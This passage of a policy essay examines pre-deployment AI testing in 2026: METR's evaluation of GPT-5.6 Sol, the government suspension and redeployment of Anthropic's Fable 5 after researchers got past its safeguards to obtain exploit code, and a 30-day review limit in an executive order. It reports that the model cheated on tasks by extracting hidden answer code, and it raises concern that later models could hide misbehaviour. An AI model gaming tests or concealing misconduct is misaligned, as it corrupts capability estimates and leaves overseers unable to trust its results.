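METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, could complete half the time. It measured a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and partly based its judgment of the model's abilities on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

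METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, but worried that later models might learn to hide theirs. METR called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems. Another month with the finished model would not give them that access.

METR also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review, but OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on secret information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Other people who work in or with a laboratory may be under similar restrictions, so a lack of complaints about a launch date is weak evidence that the date did no harm.

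### Washington slows two releases

National ambition does not always work against testing. In June 2026 the US government twice pressed its companies to launch later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

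The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify faults in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a fault. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same faults. It also said that in the weeks before launch it had tested the safeguards with the US government, AISI and private firms for thousands of hours in total.

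The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. Anthropic also tested eight other models, including one of its smallest, and all of them could produce the exploit.

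That account comes from the company that lost nearly three weeks of sales. But if the comparison with other models is right, the withdrawal did little for public safety, because anyone who wanted the exploit could have got it elsewhere. Export controls are a strange way to make a company test more, since they restrict who can use a model but don't require any evaluation. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration quoted by Steptoe, could not tell whether the order came from hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, or from extreme caution about national security.

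GPT-5.6 is a clearer case of added testing. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI gave around 20 companies access with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an "open access launch" for that day. The general release came on 9 July.

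The four private firms had started testing on 3 June. OpenAI originally planned to give them 23 days before public release, and the government's request extended that to 36. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) calls this the company's most extensive evaluation period yet and says that the company used the preview to strengthen the safeguards. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison, because the launch date changed while the company, model and testers stayed the same. OpenAI might have made some of these improvements anyway, since it keeps testing models after launch, but the public would already have been using the model with any remaining faults.

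OpenAI accepted the delay but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who could use them for defence. The delay also covered only some dangers. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* describes the administration's policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security instead of wider AI safety. A government that wants to beat its rivals has more reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from them than to delay a model that gives bad medical advice.

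### Thirty days as a limit on review

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, before either of these delays. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary system for models with advanced hacking abilities. A company could give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence.

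As written, the order sets 30 days as a maximum. A company could comply by giving the government three days, or by staying out of the system altogether. The order does not require companies to delay a launch until the government finishes its tests. A drug company, by contrast, has to wait for the FDA's approval even if the review runs late.

The maximum review period fell to 30 days during drafting. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump withdrew an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. International competition therefore probably contributed to the reduction, although the concern was about competitiveness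 in general, not a particular year. The reduction does not count as cutting a corner, because the 90-day limit was only in a draft, and 30 days was still more than any earlier federal rule had offered for this kind of testing.

The 30-day limit is looser than it appears because it applies before the release to trusted partners, not the public. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with selected companies before its general release. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then held a 13-day preview, the public would wait 43 days for the model. Officials could use the extra 13 days if they still had access.

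The limit on government access could also give other testers more time. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that allows for this would have a finished or nearly finished model for a month and could let other testers use it during the same period. That would be a large improvement for AISI, which had three working days with Opus 4.6. The benefit would disappear if the company used the 30 days to absorb development delays, as NASA's managers did with time for inspections and tests when they ran short.

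In practice, the government's power over a launch no longer depends much on the number of days in the order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the voluntary system had in effect become compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case from the other side of American politics, and points out that OpenAI agreed to its delay two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. If they are right, officials who want more than 30 days can ask for them, and few companies will refuse.

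Officials can use that power to protect a test or to cut it short. They could approve a favoured company's model after two days, or hold back a rival's for two months without testing it. Publishing a minimum review period would make rushed approvals easier to notice, and publishing a reason for each delay would help expose unjustified ones. The administration finished its detailed framework in early August 2026 but kept it secret, so laboratory staff and outside testers have no public standard for judging whether a review was too short.
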